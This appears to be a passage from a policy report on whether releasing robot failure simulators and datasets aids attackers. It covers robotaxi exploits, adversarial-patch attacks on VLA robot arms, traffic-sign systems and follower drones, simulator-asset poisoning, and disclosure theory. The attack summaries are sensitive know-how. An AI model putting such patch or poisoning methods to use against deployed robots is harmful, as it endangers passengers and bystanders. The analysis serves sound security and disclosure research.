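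Let u be the events an attacker can arrange and v the events left to chance. A safety search looks for the failure with the highest p(u) × p(v|u), the probability that u happens without an attacker multiplied by the probability of v given u. An attacker can make u happen, so only p(v|u) matters for an attack. If several chance sequences would complete the same attack, their probabilities add up.

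Falsification, the search for any failure, does not produce the attacker's ranking either. Corso and colleagues describe the search as an adversary that freely chooses the disturbances, and here it controls both the sensor noise and the object. The search would return A as readily as B. A real attacker would have to discard every failure that depends on noise or luck, or rerun the search with those disturbances left to chance.

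Treating the object as certain to be present also overstates the attacker's advantage, because the attacker may have to buy it, carry it to the right place and avoid being seen. A more careful model would subtract something for cost and risk.

A manufacturer that has already built a simulator for safety tests can make the same edit. It could mark the disturbances that a stranger could cause, rerun the search and get a list of failures to fix for security reasons. The example also suggests that releasing a short list of the likeliest failures reveals less than releasing the simulator. B might not appear on the list, but anyone with the simulator and a working copy of the robot's software could find it.

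### Traffic cones in San Francisco, 2023

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped robotaxis by placing traffic cones on them. Their group, Safe Street Rebel, campaigns against cars and for public transport. It wanted to draw attention to a state vote on expanding two driverless services, Waymo and Cruise. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, reported on the group's video demonstrating the method.

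A reporter from Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, went out with four members on the night of 8 July. They met at about 9:30 and had stopped three cars by 10:40. On their best night that week they stopped about ten, including at least one car more than once. Members said company staff could arrive within ten minutes to free a car. The group tried not to stop cars carrying passengers, but at least once they made a mistake because the windows were dark.

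The activists learned of the behaviour by chance. One member told Disconnect, a technology newsletter, that a few of them were at Critical Mass, a group bicycle ride, when they saw a car that had a cone on it and had stopped working. *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2023), quotes a slightly different account, in which several members were walking together one night when they saw the car. They were not sure whether the cone had disabled it or somebody had put the cone there because it was already disabled, so they tested whether a cone would disable a car, and it did. In both accounts, the group saw a stopped car in the street and copied what it saw.

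Nobody outside the companies seems to have known why cones stopped the cars. The activists suspected that the cone partly blocked the lidar. Mission Local wrote that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency, but a Waymo spokesperson told the site that this was incorrect. Neither company answered when reporters asked why cones disable the cars, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news site. The activists didn't need an explanation, since the cars kept stopping. A failure therefore has to recur before it can be used as an attack, but the attacker doesn't have to understand it.

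Readers of Schneier's post disagreed about whether this was a security flaw. One argued that the behaviour was a feature, because a cautious car should stop when anything seems wrong. Another replied that it was a physical security problem whatever the designers intended, because the car cannot remove the object and so anyone can exploit the stop. The second argument seems stronger. Stopping for an unknown object is sensible, but the car's makers would not want it to stay in the road until staff arrive.

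The disagreement also affects what a failure search would find. If the safety rule is that the car must never hit anything, a stationary car passes and the search would not report it. Corso and colleagues give an example of a different rule, that a vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. A car with a cone on it would break that rule. Simulators built only to find collisions and datasets that count a safe stop as a success would therefore miss the behaviour that the activists used.

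### Fifty robotaxis on a dead-end street, 2025

In July 2025, about 50 people gathered at dusk on a dead-end street in San Francisco and ordered Waymos at the same time. Riley Walz, a software engineer, organised it as a prank and made it public that October. SFist (2025), a local news site, reports that nobody took the rides and that Waymo charged each person a $5 fee, or about $250 in all. Hoodline (2025), another local site, describes photographs of the cars lined up bumper to bumper.

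Walz called the prank a DDoS (distributed denial of service), an attack in which many people or machines overwhelm a service with requests. According to Bedigan (2025), it led to a shutdown of the service in the immediate area. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos*, adds that Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. Much of the press coverage relied on Walz's own posts, and Waymo did not respond to Hong's request for comment, so the details are less certain than the general outline.

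The prank met the five conditions even though no car malfunctioned. Each car drove to the pickup point as its customer had asked. Walz and many willing friends caused the trouble by using the app to send dozens of cars to a street with one way out. A simulator that tests one car at a time could not have revealed this problem. A tester would have needed to model the whole fleet and the program that assigns cars to customers.

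None of these articles explains how Walz got the idea. He relied on the service itself, which any customer could observe, so he did not need special knowledge of how the cars fail.

### Later cases, some with passengers inside

People have also taken advantage of robotaxis that stop when somebody stands close to them. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* (2024) reported that men had blocked a car to get the phone number of a woman riding alone in it. In another case, a gang spray-painted the windows of a car with passengers inside. Hoodline's *When Waymo's Safest Feature Becomes a Trap* (2026) reported that in January 2026 a man spent about six minutes punching the windows of a stopped Waymo in San Francisco and threatening to kill its three riders. The car drove away only after he had moved off. The Hoodline article is AI-assisted and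 relies on reporting by The New York Times, which had seen a police report.

The man may not have known that the car would stay where it was. Someone who did know could plan an attack that relied on it, and the possible harm is much worse than a blocked street. The behaviour is also hard to remove, because a car that drove off while someone was standing nearby might run that person over. Waymo told riders that it would not remotely order a car to leave in that situation. Hoodline cites company data showing about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have over the same distance, and stopping for people presumably contributes to that. Waymo called the January attack a rare occurrence.

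In Denver, a man repeatedly stopped his car in front of Waymos, put cones around them and threw eggs at them. A Waymo investigator told police of about 30 recorded incidents with the same suspect, and the company sought charges in seven, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that the case became public after The Denver Post obtained a police report. A spokesperson for the district attorney said the office did not believe a crime had occurred, because there was no damage. Waymo put its cleaning costs at up to about $2,000.

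Residents of a dead-end street in Atlanta accidentally found a way to get Waymos stuck. They were tired of empty cars driving in and out, as many as 50 in an hour, and put a child's plastic road sign at the entrance to keep them away. Eight cars entered anyway and briefly got stuck trying to turn around, according to Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back*.

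### Whether a simulator or dataset played a part

None of these accounts mentions a failure simulator or dataset. The cone activists copied something they had seen, the Atlanta residents made their discovery by accident, and the other incidents relied on behaviour that any passer-by or customer could notice. Watching a robot that works in public can be better than having a dataset. The watcher sees the deployed system and can learn at once whether a stranger can cause the failure and whether it happens again. A dataset about a similar vehicle would leave most of that uncertain.

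This applies much less to robots in factories, warehouses and hospitals, where outsiders can rarely watch them. A release might give outsiders information about these robots that they could not easily get elsewhere. It also applies less to failures that are too rare or subtle to notice from the pavement, and search tools are good at finding these.

Failures may also become easier to find. Hong quotes Louay Abdelkader, a product director at the vehicle-software company QNX, as saying that attackers can use AI to identify vulnerabilities and develop exploits far faster than before. QNX has a commercial interest in the subject, and the article gives no measurements to support the claim for robotaxis.

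These incidents are a poor sample of what attackers do. Safe Street Rebel wanted publicity and invited reporters along, and Walz announced his own prank. A thief or saboteur would have good reason to keep quiet. So the cases show that people can exploit robots without failure research, but they don't rule out that someone has used it.

An absence of reported crimes also would not prove that no one has misused this material. Someone who downloads a simulator and runs it at home leaves no trace on the robot, and a successful attack may look like an ordinary malfunction. Investigators who find a dropped load or a stopped vehicle would have little reason to look into dataset downloads. Operators also know of incidents that the public does not, as the Denver police report shows. Some of the material is only about a year old, so there has been little time for anyone to misuse it and be caught.

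The absence of public reports may be only weak evidence that no one has committed a crime with a released simulator or dataset. To take another invented example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has, and a 10% chance that, if so, a public report would have made the connection. Hearing of no such report should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 18%. If reports would make the connection 90% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 2%. The lower detection rate seems more realistic because there is no routine way to trace robot incidents back to published research.

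## Whether attacks built from public models and data work on real machines

One of the five conditions for using a failure as an attack is that the failure exists on the deployed system. Outsiders rarely have that system to practise on, so an attacker would often develop the attack on a surrogate model, which is openly available, before trying it on the deployed system, whose workings are hidden. The attack is useful only if it transfers to the deployed system.

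Researchers have tested these attacks on cars, drones and robot arms, mostly with printed patterns that mislead a machine's camera. Success rates range from zero to 100%, depending largely on how closely the model used to build the attack resembles the one on the target machine, and on what the rest of the machine does with the camera's images.

### Why attacks transfer, and what stops them

Neural networks trained on similar images for similar tasks tend to represent those images in similar ways. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave the same images to two vision-language-action models (VLAs) and compared the outputs of their visual components. A linear function of one model's outputs accounted for about 65% of the variation in the other's. A pattern that distorts the features the two models share should therefore disturb both.

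The overlap shrinks when the target has a different design or different training. A pattern that works as a computer file must also work after printing, when the camera sees it at an angle, in changing light and sometimes blurred by movement. Simulated pictures are usually cleaner than real ones, so an attack developed in simulation may depend on details that a real camera never captures.

Even if the pattern misleads the model, the machine may still act correctly. Many robots smooth their movements, so one wrong command among many right ones may have little effect. In a self-driving car, the software that detects objects passes its results to other software that tracks them over time, plans a path and controls the steering, so a brief detection error may not change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier research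 in which attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time could still fail to affect the complete driving system.

### Traffic-sign attacks on four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) report what they describe as the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial cars. They presented the paper at NDSS, a computer security conference, in 2025. The attacks used stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign from the car's sign-recognition system.

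Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks whose inventors had shown that they transferred between research models in the physical world. None of the inventors had released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the inventors. On the original surrogate models, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the papers. Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

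Wang and colleagues developed each attack on two public object detectors, using public image collections. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they name five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but don't say which four they tested. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gave five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, that made 30 combinations. The team tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure in afternoon sun.

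The cars recognised the ordinary signs in every run. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run, and the other two worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, and one came from an attack with a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, had no effect on any of the four cars, although its inventors had shown it working on an unnamed commercial vehicle. Success on research models was evidently a poor predictor of success on these cars.

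The 6.67% figure is an average over combinations, so an attacker would not necessarily face those odds. Someone who rented the vulnerable car could have tried all six patterns on stop signs and found two that worked every time. The average is more relevant to an attacker who has to choose a pattern without knowing which car will come past. Even the vulnerable car recognised the speed limit sign under all six patterns.

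With only three runs per combination, a pattern that worked 60% of the time would still fail all three in about 6% of such tests. Wang and colleagues think more runs would probably give the same results, because each approach gives the camera many chances to see the sign and the outcome never varied. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, since it counts all sales of five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four.

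An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone would drive through a junction as a result, and an attentive driver might still notice the real sign. They do not know why one car was so much easier to attack than the research models. Its maker may have tuned the system to give fewer false alarms, or may have used an older model.

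### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that some of the attacks had failed because of the cars' memory, so they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as being there. Ordinary tracking software keeps an object in memory for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

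To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. To make the car display a false sign, an attack has to work only once. Suppose there are n such moments, and the attack's chance of success at moment i is pᵢ. If the moments are independent, the probabilities are:

- hiding a sign throughout: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ;
- making a false sign appear at least once: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

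In an invented example, an attack has a 0.5 chance of success at each of five moments. An attack that must hide a sign at all five succeeds 0.5⁵ of the time, or 3.1%, while one that must make a false sign appear at least once succeeds 96.9% of the time. Averaging over the five moments would give 50% for both attacks.

A pattern that misleads the camera at 20 metres will probably also mislead it at 19, so real moments are not fully independent. If the five moments always succeeded or failed together, both attacks would succeed half the time. The true success rates for a car with this kind of memory probably lie between these extremes.

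When Wang and colleagues applied their version of the formula to measurements on six research models, the average transfer rate of the three hiding attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, which is much closer to the result on the cars. The correction also lowered the rates when the attacker had full access to the target model. Two of the attacks fell from 56.8% to 6.6% and from 47.5% to 5.2%, and the third fell from 87.1% to 45.1%.

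However, memory cannot be the whole explanation, because all six patterns failed against the car that didn't remember signs, and the car that the attacks misled did remember them. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

The formula also suggests that the attacks might have hidden signs better at normal speeds, which the team could not test safely on a rooftop. At the test speed of 5 mph, a car takes five times as long to approach a sign as it would at 25 mph, so its camera has more chances to detect the sign.

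Attacks that make a car detect a false sign may be a bigger worry than attacks that hide a real one. All three source papers included both kinds, and Wang and colleagues compared the two from one paper. After the correction for memory, that paper's false-sign attack transferred to the research models 64.2% of the time and its hiding attack 12.4%. Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on the four cars, so the low success rate there is weak evidence about false-sign attacks.

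### Patterns that mislead simulated robot arms

Lu and colleagues (November 2025) and *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether a single pattern could disrupt many VLAs. Both studies used the public model OpenVLA-7B as a surrogate and made their patterns from BridgeData V2, a public collection of 60,096 recordings of real robot arms. The patterns covered about 5% of the camera's image.

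The teams then tested the patterns in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tasks. Lu and colleagues ran each task ten times, or 400 runs for each condition. Fu and colleagues ran each task 50 times on each of 12 models, or 6,000 runs with the pattern. The table gives average success rates, with Fu and colleagues' failure rates converted to success rates.

| Study | Target | Success without a pattern | Success with the pattern |
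|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 98.3% | 40.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, four specialised models | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| Lu and colleagues | π0 | 92.0% | 83.5% |
| Fu and colleagues | OpenVLA, four models | 74.5% | 0.3% |
| Fu and colleagues | UniVLA, four models | 95.0% | 26.5% |
| Fu and colleagues | CronusVLA, four models | 91.8% | 82.2% |

The patterns worked best on models closely related to the surrogate. OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA, whereas π0, which has a different design and different training data, lost less than nine percentage points. On average, Fu and colleagues' pattern made the 12 models fail 63.68% of the time, compared with about 13% without a pattern and 16% with random noise. But the effect varied widely, from nearly total failure in one family to a small effect in another. Using several camera frames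 instead of one may have helped CronusVLA, but Fu and colleagues did not test this.

Results varied widely even within the same model family. The pattern made a UniVLA model trained on one group of tasks fail every time, while one trained on another group failed only 17.8% of the time. Without the pattern, the two failed at almost the same rate, 5.6% and 5.2%. An attacker therefore could not have identified the more vulnerable model from a record of how often each normally fails.

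Older patterns were much less effective in the same test. They produced average failure rates of 18% to 21%, lower than the 23% produced by an ordinary, unoptimised picture. Attacks have clearly improved, at least in simulation.

Lu and colleagues label their results with the BridgeData V2 pattern "physical", but the robots in those tests were simulated. A pattern they made from simulated recordings did more damage to OpenVLA-OFT, cutting its success rate across all tasks to 5.75%. Fu and colleagues found that patterns from real and simulated data were about equally effective, with the simulated-data pattern causing an average failure rate of 61.64% on the 11 models other than its surrogate. Both studies tested the patterns from real recordings in a simulator, but an attacker would need patterns developed in a simulator to work in the real world.

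The later paper *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why these tests need a random pattern for comparison. In simulation, a random pattern cut the success rate of FastWAM, a robot model that also predicts how the scene will change, from 95.5% to 62.25%. The paper's own attack cut it to 32.5%, so about half of the damage came from putting an unfamiliar pattern in view. LaWAM, a similar model, was much less sensitive. It succeeded in 99% of runs without a pattern, 92.25% with a random one and 81% with one made by Lu and colleagues' method. Liu and colleagues' stronger attack reduced its success rate to about 42% or less, depending on the version.

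### Printed patterns and real arms

Lu and colleagues also tried their attack on a real robot. They printed the pattern and had the arm attempt three tasks, apparently three times each, and it failed every time. They do not name the model that controlled the arm, and they present the trial as a qualitative demonstration. They do not report a comparison with a harmless printed pattern, so we cannot tell whether the attack caused the failures or whether any unfamiliar object would have done the same. FastWAM's trouble with random patterns suggests that this distinction could matter a great deal.

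They think physical transfer is harder for two reasons. Real recordings contain more clutter, camera noise, motion blur and perspective distortion than simulated ones. Also, a simulated robot's movements follow almost directly from what the model sees, so misleading the model quickly causes a failure, while on a real robot, smoothed movements and mechanical redundancy can partly make up for bad decisions.

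The point about messy images fits their results, since the pattern made from real recordings was weaker against OpenVLA-OFT. The point about smoothing is plausible, but their experiments do not test it. Every robot in the comparison was simulated, so the mechanics of a real arm could not have caused the difference. In the only trial with a real arm, the attack never failed.

Other researchers have tried to make a robot do something specific, which is harder than making it fail. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) used a printed pattern to make a small SO-101 arm pick up a watch when it had been told to pick up a toy bee. This worked in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an older attack, though with so few trials the difference could be chance. Without a pattern, the arm picked up the bee in all 15 trials,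 so random error is unlikely to explain the eight times it picked up the watch.

When the same researchers tested transfer between versions of another VLA in simulation, the attack succeeded at most 12% of the time. An attacker who wants to cause a particular wrong action may therefore need to know the target much better than one who only wants the robot to fail.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used a printed pattern to stop a Franka arm that was putting bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the pattern entered the camera's view, resumed when the researchers removed it and stopped again when they put it back. This repeatable stop resembles the effect of the cones on San Francisco's robotaxis, although this was one demonstration on one arm. In simulation, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with full access to OpenVLA and 79% to 86% of the time without access to its internals. A harmless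 pattern scored 39.5% on the same measure.

### Complete commercial drones

Robot arms in laboratories usually run research models, which may lack safeguards that a finished product has. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested finished products, using three drones that can follow a person automatically: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. Such a drone typically keeps its distance by tracking how large the person appears in the image, and flies closer if the person seems to shrink.

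The attack uses a pattern on an umbrella to make the person seem smaller to the tracking software. The drone then approaches until someone can catch it with a net or it crashes. When Xie and colleagues built their own drone around models that they had full access to, the attack brought it dangerously close every time. The attack also misled all three commercial drones, which they tested without access to the drones' software. Full demonstrations against these drones ended in capture or a crash.

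These results are much worse for the products than those from the car test. One likely reason is that Xie and colleagues designed their attack for the whole tracking system, including how the drone controls its distance, while the sign attacks targeted only the detector. Checks elsewhere in a machine protect it less when an attacker has planned for them. Drones are also cheap compared with cars, so an attacker can practise on the actual product.

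The attack is dual-use. Xie and colleagues point out that criminals could use it against police drones, and that someone being followed by a stalker's drone could use it in self-defence.

### The missing measurement of what failure data adds

The attacks in the car test and the two VLA studies used open models and ordinary public data, such as pictures of road signs and demonstrations of robot tasks. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) assumes an attacker with the same resources, a public VLA and recordings of ordinary tasks. None of these attacks required a failure dataset or failure simulator, so withholding such tools and data would not have prevented them. Failure data might still make attacks easier to find or more reliable.

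No known study measures how much failure data or a failure simulator adds to an attacker's success, or how much effort it saves. The available evidence is indirect.

*Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) describes a different use of simulators, in which an attacker tampers with 3D objects that developers load into a simulator, so that a robot trained there learns to behave wrongly. The researchers developed the attack without access to the victim's training software and tested its effects with real 3D-printed objects. The experiment does not show what an attacker could learn from a simulator built to reveal failures.

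Goel and colleagues' altered plugs come closer, because a search for failures in simulation found plug shapes that also made a real arm fail. This is good evidence that a failure simulator's output can work on a real machine. But the researchers had access to the arm's own controller for the search, and they did not compare the results with those from plugs bent by hand.

Kanwal and colleagues compared two ways of choosing scenes, and the robot failed far more often in scenes chosen with their search tool, FATE-VLA. The comparison doesn't show how much an attacker would gain, because both methods used a working copy of the model and all the tests were in simulation.

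Researchers could directly measure how much a release helps attackers by giving several teams the same public models, demonstrations and time, and giving half of the teams a failure dataset or simulator as well. Each team would then attack a real robot that it had not been able to practise on. The difference between the groups' results would show how much the release adds to attackers' "counterfactual possession", Shevlane and Dafoe's term for what attackers would have had anyway.

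Such an experiment would have to record effort as well as success. Suppose one in 50 arrangements of objects makes a robot fail. An attacker choosing at random would need 50 attempts on average. If a dataset narrowed the choice to arrangements of which one in five causes a failure, the average would drop to five, even though the attack eventually used might be no more reliable.

Saving 45 attempts could matter a great deal to an attacker in a guarded warehouse, where every attempt risks detection, but it would hardly matter to someone running a simulator at home.

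## The arguments for publishing and for concealing

A failure dataset that saves an attacker 45 attempts could also save a manufacturer weeks of testing. Whether a release makes robots safer from attack depends on how much it helps attackers and manufacturers, and on what each can do with that help.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it during a dispute over whether to release text-generating models such as OpenAI's GPT-2, and thought that AI researchers were borrowing conclusions from computer security without checking that those conclusions applied to AI. Their framework covers deliberate misuse and leaves out the general benefits of open science, so a release that does badly on their test could still be worthwhile.

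### What attackers gain from a release

Publication adds little if attackers would have gained the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. The activists who stopped robotaxis with cones learned the trick from a stopped car in the street, so they would have learned nothing from a paper about it. But outsiders rarely see a warehouse arm at work, so a published record might be their only way of learning that it drops a certain kind of box.

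Researchers sometimes argue that withholding is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse. If ten laboratories reason this way, all ten publish, and each one's prediction about the others comes true only because nobody held back. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good rule for people who write conference or funding policies, but it is less useful to a laboratory whose rivals have already published, since withholding would then protect hardly anyone.

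Shevlane and Dafoe also prefer to judge a line of research rather than a single paper, because later work may remove the weakness that made an early version harmless. The learned robot simulator WorldLine, for example, is a poor test bed for an attacker today, but its successors may be better.

Publishing also helps attackers only if they can use what they read. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply a finding but not to make it. A skilled team with its own simulator could find a robot arm's failures without help, and someone who can't run the software would gain nothing from it. An engineer who has a copy of the arm's controller but has never written a failure search falls in between.

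The zone depends on what is released. A written description mostly helps people who can rebuild the method, working code helps less skilled people, and a trained model helps those who couldn't afford to train one. Some findings, as with the cones, need almost no skill to apply and can help nearly anyone who hasn't already heard of them. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn against dismissing a risk because the most capable attackers, such as governments, could do the research themselves.

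Knowledge meant for defence can also help an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles and can also detect them. When its developers used the detector to filter the articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A public checker for robot failures, such as Guardian, might carry the same risk.

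### What defenders gain from a release

Defenders may already have the knowledge too. When Lee and colleagues reported the conflicting messages among three aircraft, the ACAS X team already knew of the problem. A large robot manufacturer has the real controller, a simulator and a record of customer complaints. A workshop that has bought three robot arms has much less, so it would probably learn more from a release.

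A public warning is most valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which ones matter. VLAs seem to be like this, because so many small changes can make them fail. Defenders learn nothing new from a warning about a technology with only one obvious misuse.

Shevlane and Dafoe then ask how many more people would work on a solution after publication. Many laboratories could work on a failure in a public model such as OpenVLA, because anyone can retrain the model and test the result. Few would work on a failure in a discontinued delivery robot, and outsiders might have no way to change its software.

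The last two factors are whether a solution exists and how much it costs to spread, and robot failures differ greatly on both.

| Where the weakness lies | Example | Possible solution | How it reaches robots in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | A password built into a control dashboard | Change the code | An update, if owners install it |
| A learned model | An arm that cannot insert an odd-shaped plug | Retrain on the failures | An update, after tests that the new model still does everything else |
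| A sensor | A camera blinded by low sun | A better camera or a second kind of sensor | Someone fits it to every robot |
| Mechanical parts | A gripper that cannot hold slick boxes | A new gripper, or different boxes | Someone visits every robot, or the site changes its supplies |
| Intended behaviour | A car that stops when anyone stands close | Perhaps none that keeps the car safe | There may be nothing to send |

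The argument for publishing is strongest for software flaws. Makers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches many users automatically. Retraining a learned model is less certain, because a repair that works for one shape or scene may not work for the next, and it also has to work in conditions that nobody tested.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits human habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They expect these habits to be harder to change, on average, than software, although they think some solution will exist in many cases. This reason is weaker for robots, because a manufacturer can change a robot more easily than society can change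 how people recognise one another.

Robot failures also differ from one of their examples of knowledge that favours attackers, the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, which doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Goel and colleagues used odd-shaped plugs to make a robot arm fail, and the same plugs served as material for retraining it.

### When secrecy works

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), the legal scholar Peter Swire illustrates the value of secrecy with a pit covered in leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser who comes down the path, but it won't catch that person again, or anyone they have told about it. Secrecy protects a defender against a first attack, but much less against attackers who can try repeatedly and share what they learn.

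Attackers can usually make repeated attempts on a computer program. In *Security & Obscurity*, posted to a security mailing list, Aitel (2004) objected to one of Swire's examples, arguing that an attacker can run a program as often as necessary and needs only one copy. Swire replied that an attacker can't do this when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker doesn't have continuous access.

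Each argument holds for some robots. Anyone can buy a camera drone and practise attacks on it at home, so concealing its failures will not protect it for long. A hospital robot is more like a program on somebody else's system, because an outsider might get only one attempt before the staff notice. Its failures could therefore stay secret for years.

Swire adds that a defender can fill in old pits and dig new ones, so that every attack resembles a first attack. Retraining a robot's model might similarly make an attacker's list of failures outdated. In tests by Fu and colleagues, the same pattern had very different effects on differently trained versions of one model.

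He also contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which an attacker can pass many times without learning where it is. A silent alarm on a robot works like the camera. A company could therefore publish a failure but keep secret how it detects attempts to cause it.

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Swire sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Disclosing military secrets helps attackers a great deal and defenders very little, because an army can identify its own people and order them to improve the defences. Disclosure helps defenders more when they are many independent users who can't be reached without also reaching attackers and can't be ordered to act. A private report may be enough for a robotaxi company, which controls its whole fleet, but the owners of a popular robot arm are scattered across thousands of workshops, and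 many might hear of a problem only if it became public.

*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) examines when governments should release information that terrorists could use. It concludes that a government should keep a weakness secret if terrorists probably don't know of it and openness would add little protection, and should disclose it if they probably already know and openness would add a lot.

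They suggest judging what attackers know by asking whether a casual observer could see the weakness, and then searching the internet for it. If airport swabs routinely missed a class of explosives, attackers would need substantial research to discover this, so the government should keep it quiet. By contrast, anyone can see trains carrying hazardous chemicals near the US Capitol. By this test, there is little reason to conceal that robotaxis stop for cones, but more reason to conceal a rare grasping failure in a closed factory.

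Shapiro and Siegel also distinguish information about known weak points, such as a record of one robot's flaw, from general information that helps people find new ones, such as a failure search tool. In their analysis of the second kind, a government and a terrorist group both search a fixed set of targets for weaknesses, and a release speeds up both searches. If the government finds and fixes weaknesses much faster, terrorists gain little by continuing to look, because the best remaining targets may soon have defences. Releasing the information can then reduce expected harm even though it helps terrorists search.

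Robot manufacturers might have the same advantage, since they have the real controller and attackers often don't. But the argument depends on weaknesses being limited in number and on the defender being able to fix those it finds. A learned model may have a vast number of failures, and retraining may introduce new ones. The advantage also disappears if the manufacturer never searches for failures.

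### Master keys and a flaw with no cheap fix

One dispute over publishing a flaw that was expensive to fix concerned door locks. Many offices and apartment buildings use a master key, which opens every lock in the building. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Labs, found that someone with the key to one lock could work out the master key. *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003) announced his finding and warned that there was no simple or completely effective countermeasure other than replacing the system with one that had no master key.

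Blaze had shared the details quietly with the lock trade, the police and security specialists. He made them public after seeing evidence that they were already spreading among criminals. His notice listed ways to limit the damage, such as using separate master keys for different departments.

In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), Blaze says that most of the angry letters he got from locksmiths claimed both that everybody already knew about the flaw and that it was too dangerous to publish. These claims are compatible, though Blaze dismisses them as contradictory. Locksmiths and some burglars could have known the method while many other people who were able to use it had never heard of it. Those other people are the middle group in Shevlane and Dafoe's account.

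Blaze has a better answer. He had heard that the lock trade had known of the flaw for more than fifty years without warning its customers. Resistant designs were available, but customers had no reason to ask for them and kept buying vulnerable locks.

Sassaman (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed*, gave the trade's side on another mailing list. David Wagner had asked what good it did to know of a weakness without warning users or fixing it. Sassaman replied that the prevailing view in physical security was that users are not the best judges of the threats they face, and that the lock is rarely the weakest point anyway. This explains why a locksmith might not press every shopkeeper to buy an expensive lock, but it is a weaker reason for not telling the manager of a large apartment building about the weakness, since the manager might have chosen a different system.

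Blaze wrote within days of the first press coverage, too early to know how many owners replaced their locks or how many burglars learned the method, so we can't tell from this case whether publication reduced crime. The case does show that a warning can help people choose their next lock even when they can't afford to replace their current one. The same could apply to someone choosing between robots with different sensors.

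### Attackers multiplied by months

As a simple model of the trade-off, suppose the harm from a flaw is proportional to A × T, where A is the number of attackers who know how to use it and T is the number of months it remains usable. The numbers here are invented.

| Situation | If published | If concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Publication leads to a fix in three months | 10 × 3 = 30 | 2 × 36 = 72 |
| Publication leads to no fix | 10 × 36 = 360 | 2 × 36 = 72 |
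| No fix, and eight attackers would find the flaw anyway | 10 × 36 = 360 | 8 × 36 = 288 |

In the first situation, publication raises the number of attackers from two to ten but shortens the exposure from 36 months to three, so the harm falls by more than half. Without a fix, all ten attackers have the full 36 months, and the harm is five times as great as it would be without publication. If eight attackers would find the flaw anyway, publication without a fix increases the harm by only a quarter.

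Publication reduces harm only if it shortens the exposure by a larger factor than it multiplies the number of capable attackers. If T is the length of exposure, A is the number of capable attackers, and p and c stand for published and concealed, the condition is Tc/Tp > Ap/Ac. For example, if a flaw would stay exposed for 36 months under concealment, and publication would raise the number of capable attackers from two to ten, the fix has to arrive within 7.2 months of publication. If there would already be eight capable attackers under concealment, the limit is 28.8 months.

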